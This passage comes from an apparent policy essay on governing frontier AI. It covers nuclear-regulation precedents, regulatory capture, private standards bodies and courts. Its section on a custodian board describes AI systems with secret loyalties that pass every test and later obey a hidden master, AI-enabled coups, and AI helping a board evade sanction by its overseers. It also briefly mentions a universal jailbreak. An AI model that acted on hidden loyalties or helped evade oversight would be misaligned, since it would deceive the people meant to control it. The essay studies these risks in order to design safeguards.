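Military use is the hardest problem. Congress could leave weapons out of the NRC's work because a power station and a bomb are different objects, and the NRC's *Governing Legislation* confirms that the agency does not regulate defence nuclear facilities. But the same AI model may help both a hospital and an army, so a civilian board that licensed it would be making a decision about defence, even unintentionally.

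The NRC's separation of safety regulation from industry promotion is the feature that best applies to AI. The federal centre that tests frontier models belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. The centre could be moved out of the department without protecting any official from dismissal. The 1957 rule requiring publication of experts' reports on licence applications would also suit AI, with exceptions for details that would help attackers. Davis-Besse is a good reason to require regulators to record why they allowed a delay.

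The two-stage reactor licence, with one permit to build and another to operate, resembles the AI licensing board's power over both training and release. The owners of the Lake Erie reactor had spent $8 million before they had a permit, and each further stage of construction would have made a refusal more expensive. An AI board that let training begin while safety questions were still open would face the same pressure to approve release.

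### What voters gained and lost

Insulating the regulator may have increased public trust in reactor regulation, but the evidence is thin. The NRC (2014) credits its separation from the promoters of nuclear power with ensuring credible oversight, but this is the agency's own assessment. Polls do not settle the matter, because they mostly asked about nuclear power rather than its regulation. After Three Mile Island, one survey found for the first time that more people opposed new plants than favoured them, though the public did not want to close existing ones.

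The drawback may have been a regulator with little reason to consider the country's energy needs. If a coal plant ran in place of a reactor that was never built, the NRC was not held responsible for the harm from the smoke. It did give some weight to its licensees' costs, as Davis-Besse shows, but it had less reason to weigh lung disease among people it didn't license. Voters who wanted a different balance had to work through Congress, which took half a century to rewrite the NRC's mission. An AI board with orders only to prevent disasters would have as little reason to consider the medicines it delayed, unless its statute specified how much weight to give them.

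For-cause protection did not stop a president who was willing to ignore it. Voters now know whom to hold responsible for reactor safety. But a reactor's first licence runs for 40 years, so if the new rules make an accident more likely, the accident will probably happen under a president who had no part in making them.

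## Capture by the AI companies

Critics often call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission captured, and some would probably say the same of an AI licensing board within a few years. Capture occurs when a regulated industry acts to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The charge is easy to make because almost any decision that pleases a company can look like evidence of capture.

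### Theories and tests of capture

The classic account is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as something industries buy from politicians. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors or hold back rival products, and the industry offers votes and campaign money in return. Companies usually outbid the public because each one has far more at stake than any one household. If a licensing rule earns five companies $100 million each and costs 100 million households $10 each, the households lose twice what the companies gain. But a household has little reason to fight over $10, while each company could spend $20 million on lobbyists and still gain $80 million.

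In Stigler's theory, capture is the normal condition of regulation, which tempts people to infer it from results alone. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest was, show that regulation shifted away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. A regulator that is merely lazy, underfunded or wrong does not meet this test.

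The hardest part of showing that an AI regulator has been captured is saying what the public interest was. If a licensing board approves a risky model that helps chemists, its members may have given in to the developer, or they may have thought the benefit to chemistry was worth the risk. Critics could tell the difference more easily if Congress had set the acceptable trade-off by law.

Companies can influence a regulator through money and jobs, and this is the kind of capture most people have in mind. A board member who hopes to work for a developer after her term has a reason not to annoy it. A developer can also give money to the politicians who appoint her.

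Developers can capture the board without bribes or job offers by controlling its information. If they choose which tests the board sees, seven honest members may decide exactly as the developers want. Capture through a shared outlook is subtler. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, describes "cultural capture", in which regulators side with people they identify with, admire or know socially. A former laboratory researcher may sincerely believe that the safest course is to keep the most careful company in the lead. She might be right, and she may believe it without any company having asked her to, so this influence is hard to classify as capture under a test that requires intent.

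### Why frontier AI is exposed

Only six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, and a group that small can easily agree on a position. AI safety experts also have few possible employers as a result. But these companies are rivals. Mark Thomas, a lawyer who favours an industry-run regulator, argues in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that some developer will always gain from strict enforcement of a given rule, because each rule burdens some companies more than others. A regulator could learn a lot from companies informing on each other, but this would not help with rules that all of them dislike.

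Pay is a harder problem to solve. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. The federal testing centre's entire annual budget would pay for only ten such engineers. The Council on Foreign Relations says that people who can test these systems properly are the scarcest resource of all, and that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies.

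The companies also control what outsiders can examine. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, evaluators get access to a model at the developer's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. A reactor inspector can walk around the plant and take her own measurements, but a model tester who asks awkward questions may lose access to the next model. Without an agreed measure of danger, a developer can also dispute a bad result in good faith.

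### Money, jobs and access in 2025 and 2026

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on politics, though not all on the same side. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light rules for AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. Stigler's theory assumes that companies in an industry want the same things from government, but AI companies evidently do not. Still, both sums are far larger than people worried about AI could raise in small donations, so candidates may hear two corporate views of AI policy and few others.

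People also move between the companies, their investors and the government. Sriram Krishnan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became a senior White House adviser on AI in January 2025. He left in June 2026. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly approached him about running their own standards body, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser to that body, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre.

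These careers show how small the field is, but they are weak evidence of capture. Christiano's two roles create an obvious conflict of interest, yet barring everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the models. The government has also turned away people with these ties, including the former Anthropic researcher it had chosen to direct the testing centre.

Outside testers have had more success than one would expect if the companies had captured them. Gadinis recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats all the safeguards) and published the result, which a captured tester would be unlikely to do. METR, an independent evaluator, had a month in the spring of 2026 with unreleased models at four laboratories. But the companies agreed to all of this, and they could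 refuse just when a model worried them.

### A private regulator in place of an agency

*Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of federal agencies, but he cannot dismiss the directors of a private corporation. People who want AI oversight that outlasts an administration have therefore turned to private bodies. Most of them copy FINRA, the brokers' regulator. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means a private body that makes and enforces binding rules under a government supervisor. Its supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

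The idea is slightly older than the ruling. Thomas first proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google published its own in June. Under Google's plan, as the Council on Foreign Relations describes it, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, and later required to sell the model in the United States. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a standards body with a board of independent technical experts, industry funding and federal oversight. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted the body to be able to slow the whole industry if necessary.

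The administration was working on something similar. Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The plan would have given AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting safety standards. Gadinis later described the Treasury's regulator as reporting to a Treasury official, so the plan may have changed over the summer.

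A draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation then circulated inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that the order had stalled by 28 August. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support within the administration. A Chinese account, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it. Both explanations could be true, since their opposition may have led officials to withhold support.

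If those objections did stop the order, the episode meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test, because two executives wanted less regulation, acted to get it, and federal policy moved their way. The test also requires that policy move away from the public interest, which is much less clear here. Other executives had lobbied for a regulator of this kind, and a critic could as easily argue that the order itself was capture because it would have let the industry write its own rules.

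The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to 李. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a plan for a body with no government oversight, which the companies hoped to launch by early 2027.

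The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would set standards for outside testing before release, accident reporting and auditor qualification. The companies were still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself. Stan notes that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably escape its first round of assessments. 李 reports that some in the industry worry the standards could later become a barrier to companies that had no part in writing them. Stigler thought control over new entrants was one of the main things an industry wants from regulation. Even a well-meant safety standard could keep out new companies, for example by requiring tests that only a very large company can afford.

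### Thomas's board

Thomas has the most detailed answer to the objection that a FINRA for AI would be captured from the start. Congress would require every developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations to join. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. A federal supervisor would set the membership threshold, because existing members would otherwise set it to suit themselves. Thomas would build this supervisor out of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

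Independent governors, with no material business ties to the members, would outnumber industry governors by two or three. (FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.) They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. If the board failed to write an adequate rule when the supervisor asked for one, the supervisor could impose its own. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the budget, so that no single developer could threaten it.

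The weak point is how independent governors get their seats. Each candidate would need a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the sitting independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, which is reasonable, but on a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate they feared. The independent governors' majority is also thin. If two of the 12 usually sided with the industry, the industry would have 12 votes out of 22. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a related concern about FINRA called "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually move the board away from public priorities.

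### The accounting model

Gadinis would separate the people who write the standards from the companies altogether. His precedent is international accounting. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee in London to write standards, and for about 25 years it worked like a club. Then the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no say over what it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

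This precedent suggests that a private body can become good at setting standards, but the club reformed because a powerful public regulator refused to accept its work. SAFA would face no such pressure unless a government, or perhaps insurers and large customers, refused to rely on its standards. The case also concerns only the setting of accounting rules. Companies still choose and pay the auditors who check whether they follow those rules, and Enron's auditor approved its accounts until shortly before the company collapsed in 2001.

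### Whom the private bodies would answer to

| Body | Who would pay | Whom it would answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's and Google's standards body | AI companies | A federal overseer |
| Treasury proposal | Undecided in July | The SEC or a Treasury official |
| Thomas's board | Sellers of computing power | A supervisor in the Commerce Department, then the courts |
| Board on the accounting model | A separate foundation | Public regulators, but only over appointments |
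| SAFA | Probably its founders | Its founders |
| Auditors under the September accord | The company under audit | A committee of that company's board |

Voters have some influence over every body with a federal supervisor, because they elect the president, who can dismiss the supervisor. That influence is weakest under the accounting model, where the regulators could reject a candidate but not a standard. Elected officials would have to pass a law before they could give SAFA an order, so it would be better protected from politicians than any of the other bodies, but it would also be the most vulnerable to capture by the companies.

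Steele (2026), in *AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws on the history of financial crises to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas largely agrees, since a supervisor could undo most of what his board did. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further by having neutral funders pay for the standards and limiting industry money to shared testing tools. It compares developers who fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 crisis.

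### Whether a private body may regulate

Lawyers also object that the Constitution does not let Congress give government power to private parties. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help a public agency but must remain subordinate to it.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, and the court thought the firm would probably win its argument that a private body cannot do that alone. An AI body that banned a developer's main model would be in the same position as FINRA. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), however, the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund. The company works out how much money the fund needs, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes the final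 decision, and six of the nine justices found that sufficient.

Together, the two cases suggest that a FINRA for AI could survive a legal challenge if a public official made the final decision on every serious penalty. Thomas accepts this, and adds that some courts expect the supervisor to be able to edit the private body's rules. But the powers that would put the body on firmer legal ground would also make it less independent. After *Slaughter*, the supervisor works for the president, so a president who wanted a model released could get the supervisor to overturn a ban on it. The private board could still publish its findings, which would force the president to act openly.

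Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, thinks that even a supervised body would be unlawful. In a commentary for the foundation, he argues that FINRA enforces federal law through people who were not appointed as the Constitution requires, and that an AI regulator modeled on it would have the same defect. The courts have let FINRA operate for years, and the foundation was still pressing the argument in a pending case in July. A Supreme Court that takes a strict view of presidential power might find the argument attractive.

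In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Freedman tries to avoid both legal objections by giving private bodies no coercive power. Competing private testers would measure what a model can do, and elected or accountable officials would decide what to do about it. Testers would lose their accreditation if they lost their independence. A reader commenting below the article asks why the administration would respect a measurement it disliked, when it had already overridden Anthropic's own assessment in June. Freedman's plan would not require the administration to respect it. His better answer is that findings published by many testers are harder to suppress than one agency's.

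Competition among testers could also make capture worse. If developers choose their own testers, they may give the most business to those that find the fewest problems.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Wilf-Townsend mentions as a warning, shows how badly this can go and how to improve it. Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, the factory chose and paid the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with the regulator, covering 473 factories, and published the results in 2013.

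About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

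Because the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, the trial cannot show how much each change mattered. AI would also be harder to audit. An engineer can check a chimney reading with a second probe, but two competent teams may test the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is. Assigning auditors at random does less good when there are only three or four of them, all hoping to work for the same companies one day. In the trial, the state regulator could also close a plant, so honest reports had consequences.

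Still, this is about the best evidence available on auditors' incentives, and American AI policy is following the arrangement that failed. Even the FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers choose among licensed auditors and pay them. The September accord does not even require auditors to be licensed, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

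On 3 December 2026 the six signatories met the administration's task force and agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

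The companies could apply the main lesson from Gujarat without a new law. They could pay into a common fund and let someone else, perhaps a university or the federal testing centre, assign the auditors. If they refused, that would be a reason to doubt how much they want an honest audit.

### Whether insulation helps

A president who can dismiss the licensing board's members can remove those who favor the AI companies, but the companies can also control the board through the president. Protecting members from dismissal by the president prevents both.

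Insulating members from dismissal would make capture hard to reverse. Suppose four of the seven came to favour the largest developer. Siding with a company on policy is not neglect of duty, so a president elected on a promise to be tougher on AI companies could not dismiss them. He would have to wait for their terms to end, or persuade Congress to change the law while the developer lobbied against it. Over ten years of talking mostly to the same few companies, even members who arrived as sceptics might come to share the companies' outlook.

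Without insulation, though, a company needs to win over only the president, and large AI companies have little trouble getting a meeting. An insulated board is harder to lobby because a company has to persuade four members who never need campaign money. If two executives' objections did stop the August draft, the officials they influenced all worked for the president. Opponents of insulation can rightly point out that the president at least hears from other people too, including voters who fear AI, but those people rarely get a meeting.

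Maggetti's study of European regulators does not settle whether political insulation prevents capture. Insulation probably lowers the risk of capture through money, because campaign donations mainly influence people who run for office. But it does not stop a developer from deciding which tests the board sees, and it may strengthen the outlook the board shares with developers by keeping newcomers out.

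Insulating the authority from the president protects the public if the president is close to the AI companies, but hinders a president who wants to confront them. Congress cannot know which kind of president will hold office over the next ten years. A legal right to test any frontier model, including those a company keeps for its own use, would be useful under either.

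## When the board itself holds the most capable AI

The custodian board would be harder for AI companies to capture than the licensing board, because it would run the most capable system itself and would not depend on a developer to show it the right tests. The worry is that its seven members could become an independent power, and that no voter, president or legislature could replace them.

### How a board could become self-perpetuating

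Even if Congress gives the custodian board honest members and a careful statute, elected officials could lose control of it in four steps, and nobody would have to plan them.

1. The board comes to know far more than its overseers. Only its staff have used the system at full strength, so a senator who asks what it can do gets an answer that the board wrote, probably with the system's help.
2. The board gains influence over who joins it. The president still nominates members, but few outsiders understand the system, so the credible candidates are the board's own senior staff and people they recommend.
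3. Other institutions start to need the board. Once hospitals and the power grid's security teams rely on its system, a legislator who wants to restrain it has to say what they will do without it.
4. The board replaces staff with AI, which leaves fewer people able to refuse an improper order.

Congress could still repeal the statute, but by then it would depend on the board for services and for most of its information about the board.

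*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI that companies use internally, describes an unintentional seizure of power in which governments come to depend on one developer's AI for critical operations. Governments could come to depend on a public body's AI in the same way. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Cotra expects that every military will eventually depend wholly on AI to protect it from other countries' AI, which would make the owner of the protective system very hard to defy.

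The fourth step removes a safeguard that no statute mentions, the board's dependence on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. A custodian board that sold its system's services and employed few people would need neither taxpayers nor a large workforce. The paper's argument concerns whole societies over a long period, but a single agency could stop depending on people much sooner.

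### When a board obeys

A board has reason to obey its overseers if defying them is a bad bet. Let p be the chance that defiance brings a sanction, S the cost of that sanction to the board, and g the board's gain from defiance. The board obeys when

pS > g

The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Board | p | S | pS | g | Obeys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing board | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 5 | Yes |
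| Custodian board | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 20 | No |
| Custodian board that is certain to face a sanction | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | No |

On these numbers, better oversight alone could not make the custodian board obey. Congress would also have to make the sanction more than twice as severe or give the board less to gain from disobeying.

More capable AI may both lower p and raise g. To sanction the board, overseers have to notice the defiance, decide to act and enforce their decision. If the chances of these are 60%, 70% and 70%, p is only about 0.3. A capable system could help the board explain away suspicious evidence, legislators who need its services might hesitate to act, and board members might keep control of the system after Congress had dismissed them. g also grows as the system becomes more capable. A licensing board that defied Congress would gain the decision it wanted on one model, while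 a custodian board would also keep a system that could help it win the next dispute.

Overseers could also raise p by using AI to search the board's records, but only if their own system were nearly as good as the board's.

The condition applies to honest board members as well as schemers, because g can be large for both. If honest members believed that Congress was about to order something catastrophic, they would see disobeying as an enormous gain for everyone.

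### Robert Moses and J. Edgar Hoover

Robert Moses lost his only race for governor of New York in a landslide, yet he dominated the state's public works for more than four decades. His main source of power was the Triborough Bridge Authority, a public corporation that built bridges and collected the tolls. By law it had to close once it had paid off its bonds. In 1937 Moses drafted an amendment that let it keep replacing old bonds with new ones, so it never had to close. He put the amendment many pages away from the clause about the authority's lifespan. The tolls also multiplied his power, because each dollar of yearly income could support about $18 of new bonds, which could pay for more toll bridges.

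According to *The Power Broker* (Caro, 1974), Triborough spent about $1 million a year on legal fees, insurance commissions and public relations, which Moses shared out among political leaders according to their influence. Banks, unions and contractors all wanted his next project. The public could not easily find this out because courts let public authorities keep their records closed, as private companies could. President Franklin Roosevelt tried to punish Moses but had to retreat because Moses was so popular. When Moses threatened to resign, Mayor Robert Wagner gave in and signed his reappointment.

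An elected governor, Nelson Rockefeller, eventually removed Moses by pushing through a merger. *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (Ballon and Jackson, 2015) recounts that Moses lost the chairmanship in 1968, when Triborough merged with a larger transport authority. Triborough's contracts with its bondholders might have blocked the merger, but the bank that represented them was Chase Manhattan, which Rockefeller's brother David ran. Without that family connection, the governor might have lost. In 1977 the Supreme Court stopped New Jersey from repealing a promise to another authority's bondholders, which shows how far contracts can put a public body beyond a legislature's reach.

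Moses's record is also the best argument for giving such a body power. Ballon and Jackson place him in a New York tradition of daring public works that includes the Brooklyn Bridge and the subway. Caro is much harsher, and counts 250,000 people whom Moses forced from their homes for highways. But even he concedes that ordinary politics had been unable to build what the city needed, and he declines to say that New York would have been better off without Moses.

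J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in 1972, with almost no legal protection against dismissal. Any of the eight presidents he served could have had him removed, but he was popular and politicians feared what was in his files. Lyndon Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement, and Richard Nixon considered removing him but backed down. The public learned of the FBI's secret campaign against political groups after activists burgled one of its offices in 1971. A Senate investigation followed, and in 1976 Congress limited future directors to a single ten-year term.

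Congress meant those ten years as a maximum, and a president can still dismiss an FBI director earlier. The custodian board's ten-year terms would instead guarantee its members their jobs. The members could also have both men's advantages, because politicians would need the board's services, as they needed Moses's projects, and a system that guarded the government's computers might collect as many secrets as Hoover's agents did.

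### The OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had formal power that they could not use. A non-profit board with no legal duty to maximise investors' profits controlled the company, which makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave few details. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied the company's computing power, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

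The employees were not acting for the public. Many expected to sell valuable shares, and no voter had a say. The threat of a similar walkout might restrain a custodian board that abused its power, but only while the board needed its staff.

A board designed to survive such a revolt would have its own computers and depend less on any group of employees. The same changes would help a custodian board resist Congress.

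### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case that a small group could seize a state this way in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many attempts failed because they refused. Advanced AI could do the work of those people. Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers:

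- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him and not to the law or the institution.
- A developer could build in a secret loyalty, so that a system behaves properly in every test and later obeys its hidden master.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, such as military planning or cyberattack.

Proposed safeguards against AI-assisted coups include training AI systems to refuse to help, checking them for secret loyalties, and sharing access among several institutions. A custodian board concentrates access by design, because its purpose is to keep the best system in a few hands. It could reduce the risk that the system has secret loyalties or would help with a coup by letting outsiders inspect how it trains the system.

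Forethought's earlier note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), asked whether the West should merge its AGI projects into one. A merger would end racing between Western companies and might make the system harder to steal, but it could also push China to move faster. Merging would also concentrate power by removing rivals able to expose misconduct, leaving everyone else with worse access to advanced AI, and tying the project more closely to the US government. Forethought's best guess, though a very uncertain one, is that merging would do more harm than good.

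Insulating the custodian board from the president would address only the last of these problems. The board would still have no rivals and could still keep the best AI from everyone else. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and barring the project from political lobbying and from buying media companies. But it doubts these rules would hold, because such a powerful project could ignore them, whereas a company that must compete for customers has its own reasons to share.

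Several later writers doubt that AI would free rulers from depending on other people. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument he made with the security expert Bruce Schneier that a ruler who replaces officials with AI comes to depend on the few engineers who maintain it, whose work he cannot judge. These engineers can delay a warning or alter what he sees. Gunitsky compares them to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who helped bring down Nero by abandoning him. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, similarly argues that AI helps autocrats watch people, but that autocrats still need enforcers, who may shirk or disobey.

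This is a good reason to doubt that the seven members could easily become dictators. It is less reassuring about the custodian board as an institution, because power might pass to a few engineers who never went through presidential nomination or Senate questioning. Gunitsky also limits his claim to the foreseeable future, and the claim gets weaker as AI systems do more of their own maintenance.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing power by force is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. But the paper is about AI systems that act on their own, whereas a public board would start with legal authority and people used to following its instructions.

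The board would not need to use force either. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi presented, Hadshar described how power could become extremely concentrated without a coup, and doubted that checks designed for human speed would work on huge numbers of fast AI workers. The system may carry out thousands of decisions in the three months a committee might take to arrange a hearing.

### A board or an elected leader

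The realistic alternative to the board may be a president with the same system, who would start with much more power because he commands the armed forces and directs federal prosecutors. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those limitations. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts, which lowers S for a president but not for board members.

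The pseudonymous writer nonplus, in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government, and routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. These are largely gut estimates, as nonplus admits. They support keeping the system away from presidents, but a seven-member board that controlled it would also be a group of fewer than 25 people.

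The board's main advantage is that four of its seven members have to agree. Suppose each member, like the president, has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse the system, independently of the others. The chance that at least four are willing is then about 0.3%, compared with 10% for the president. But this assumes that the system will not run without four votes. If any one member could operate it alone, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 52%. So the access controls may matter more than the number of members, and they have to apply to the engineers too.

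A president's main advantage over a board is that his term ends on a known date. Millions of people also watch what he does, while a board's power might grow slowly without attracting much attention. Elections restrain a president less if he can use the AI to influence or ignore the next one, but soldiers, judges and voters can at least easily recognise an attempt to stay in office after his term has expired. Members of a custodian board could lawfully serve for ten years, so their staying in office that long would not give the same warning.

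### Which is easier to reverse

Legally, a president's control is easier to reverse than a board's, because a successor takes over the system automatically. Congress would have to pass a law to take it from the board, possibly over a veto. In practice, someone also has to hand over the passwords, the data centres and every copy of the model. A president or board that refused would be hard to remove.

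Current American law weakens the case for a custodian board, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss its members at will. Creating the board might therefore do little more than gather the best AI in one place for a president to take over. Leaving the AI with several competing companies has its own dangers, including their influence over government, but a president would then have to take control of more than one company. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that the leading companies were within a few months of one another, though she warned that one could pull far ahead if AI sped up AI research.

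A charter that expires, like those of the early American banks, would help if the board could not extend it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours an explicitly interim arrangement for the first AGI project, with permanent rules to follow. Moses's authority also had an expiry date, but the refinancing clause let him postpone it. Congress should therefore be especially suspicious of any technical amendment that the board drafts.

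### Dividing custody, authorisation and inspection

Congress could split the custodian board's job among three bodies. One would hold the system and keep it secure, another would authorise each new use, and a third would inspect the records and report to Congress. No body could do much with the system on its own, which would lower g, and inspection would raise p. If this cut the custodian's g from 20 to 4 and raised p to 0.6, pS would be 6, which is more than g, so the custodian would have reason to obey.

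The protection works only if the three bodies are actually separate. If each had an independent 20% chance of agreeing to an improper use, all three would agree only 0.8% of the time. But if they all asked the same AI system for advice, a secret loyalty in that system could mislead all three at once. The inspectors would need a model from another developer, which is another reason not to let one project absorb all the others.

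Requiring all three bodies to agree would also block some proper uses. If each independently approved 90% of good requests, only about 73% would get through. That might be tolerable for a new kind of research but not during a cyberattack on hospitals. Congress could reduce the delay by approving routine and emergency uses in advance, requiring agreement only for new ones, and letting any one of the three bodies suspend a use for a few days. If they deadlocked, the system would then usually carry on with its existing work. This seems reasonable for a system this powerful, though it favours whoever benefits from the uses already approved.

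Keeping the bodies separate is the harder problem. After the Second World War, Congress gave custody of nuclear weapons to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, although the armed forces would use them. The military wanted custody so it could act quickly in an emergency. President Harry Truman refused in 1948 but began handing over bombs in 1951, during the Korean War, and by about 1960 the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

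## Courts as the check on the authority

Someone has to enforce the legal limits on an AGI authority, such as a rule separating custody of a system from its use. In the United States, that job falls mostly to federal judges. Courts are one forum among several, but they can cancel a single decision without disturbing the rest of the authority's work.

### What a judge can do to an agency

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to set it aside. The judge can interpret the statute, test the agency's evidence and reasoning, make the agency follow the required procedure, and protect constitutional rights. How closely the judge reviews the decision depends on which of these is in dispute.

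For 40 years, judges who found a statute unclear had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. This was called *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended this rule by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, especially if it draws on technical knowledge, but it doesn't bind them.

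Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency, by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides only where the discretion ends and whether the agency used it sensibly. Suppose a statute covers "frontier models" without defining them, and the licensing board decides that this includes a modified copy of an older model. A judge now decides whether that reading is right, whereas before 2024 she would have asked only whether it was reasonable. If the statute said "frontier models, as the board defines them by rule", the board would have most of the freedom that agencies had before 2024. *Loper Bright* is therefore a bigger problem for existing agencies with old statutes than for an agency Congress has yet to create.

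Courts apply a gentler test to findings of fact and choices of policy, asking whether they are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency passes if it looked at the relevant evidence, considered the important objections and explained how it got from the evidence to its decision. The judge generally considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time. Courts can also review a president's dismissal of an official, as they did in *Trump v. Cook*, but after *Slaughter* that protects very few officials. The "arbitrary" or "capricious" test would still limit a president who controls the board, because new members who reversed a refusal would have to explain why the staff's warnings no longer mattered.

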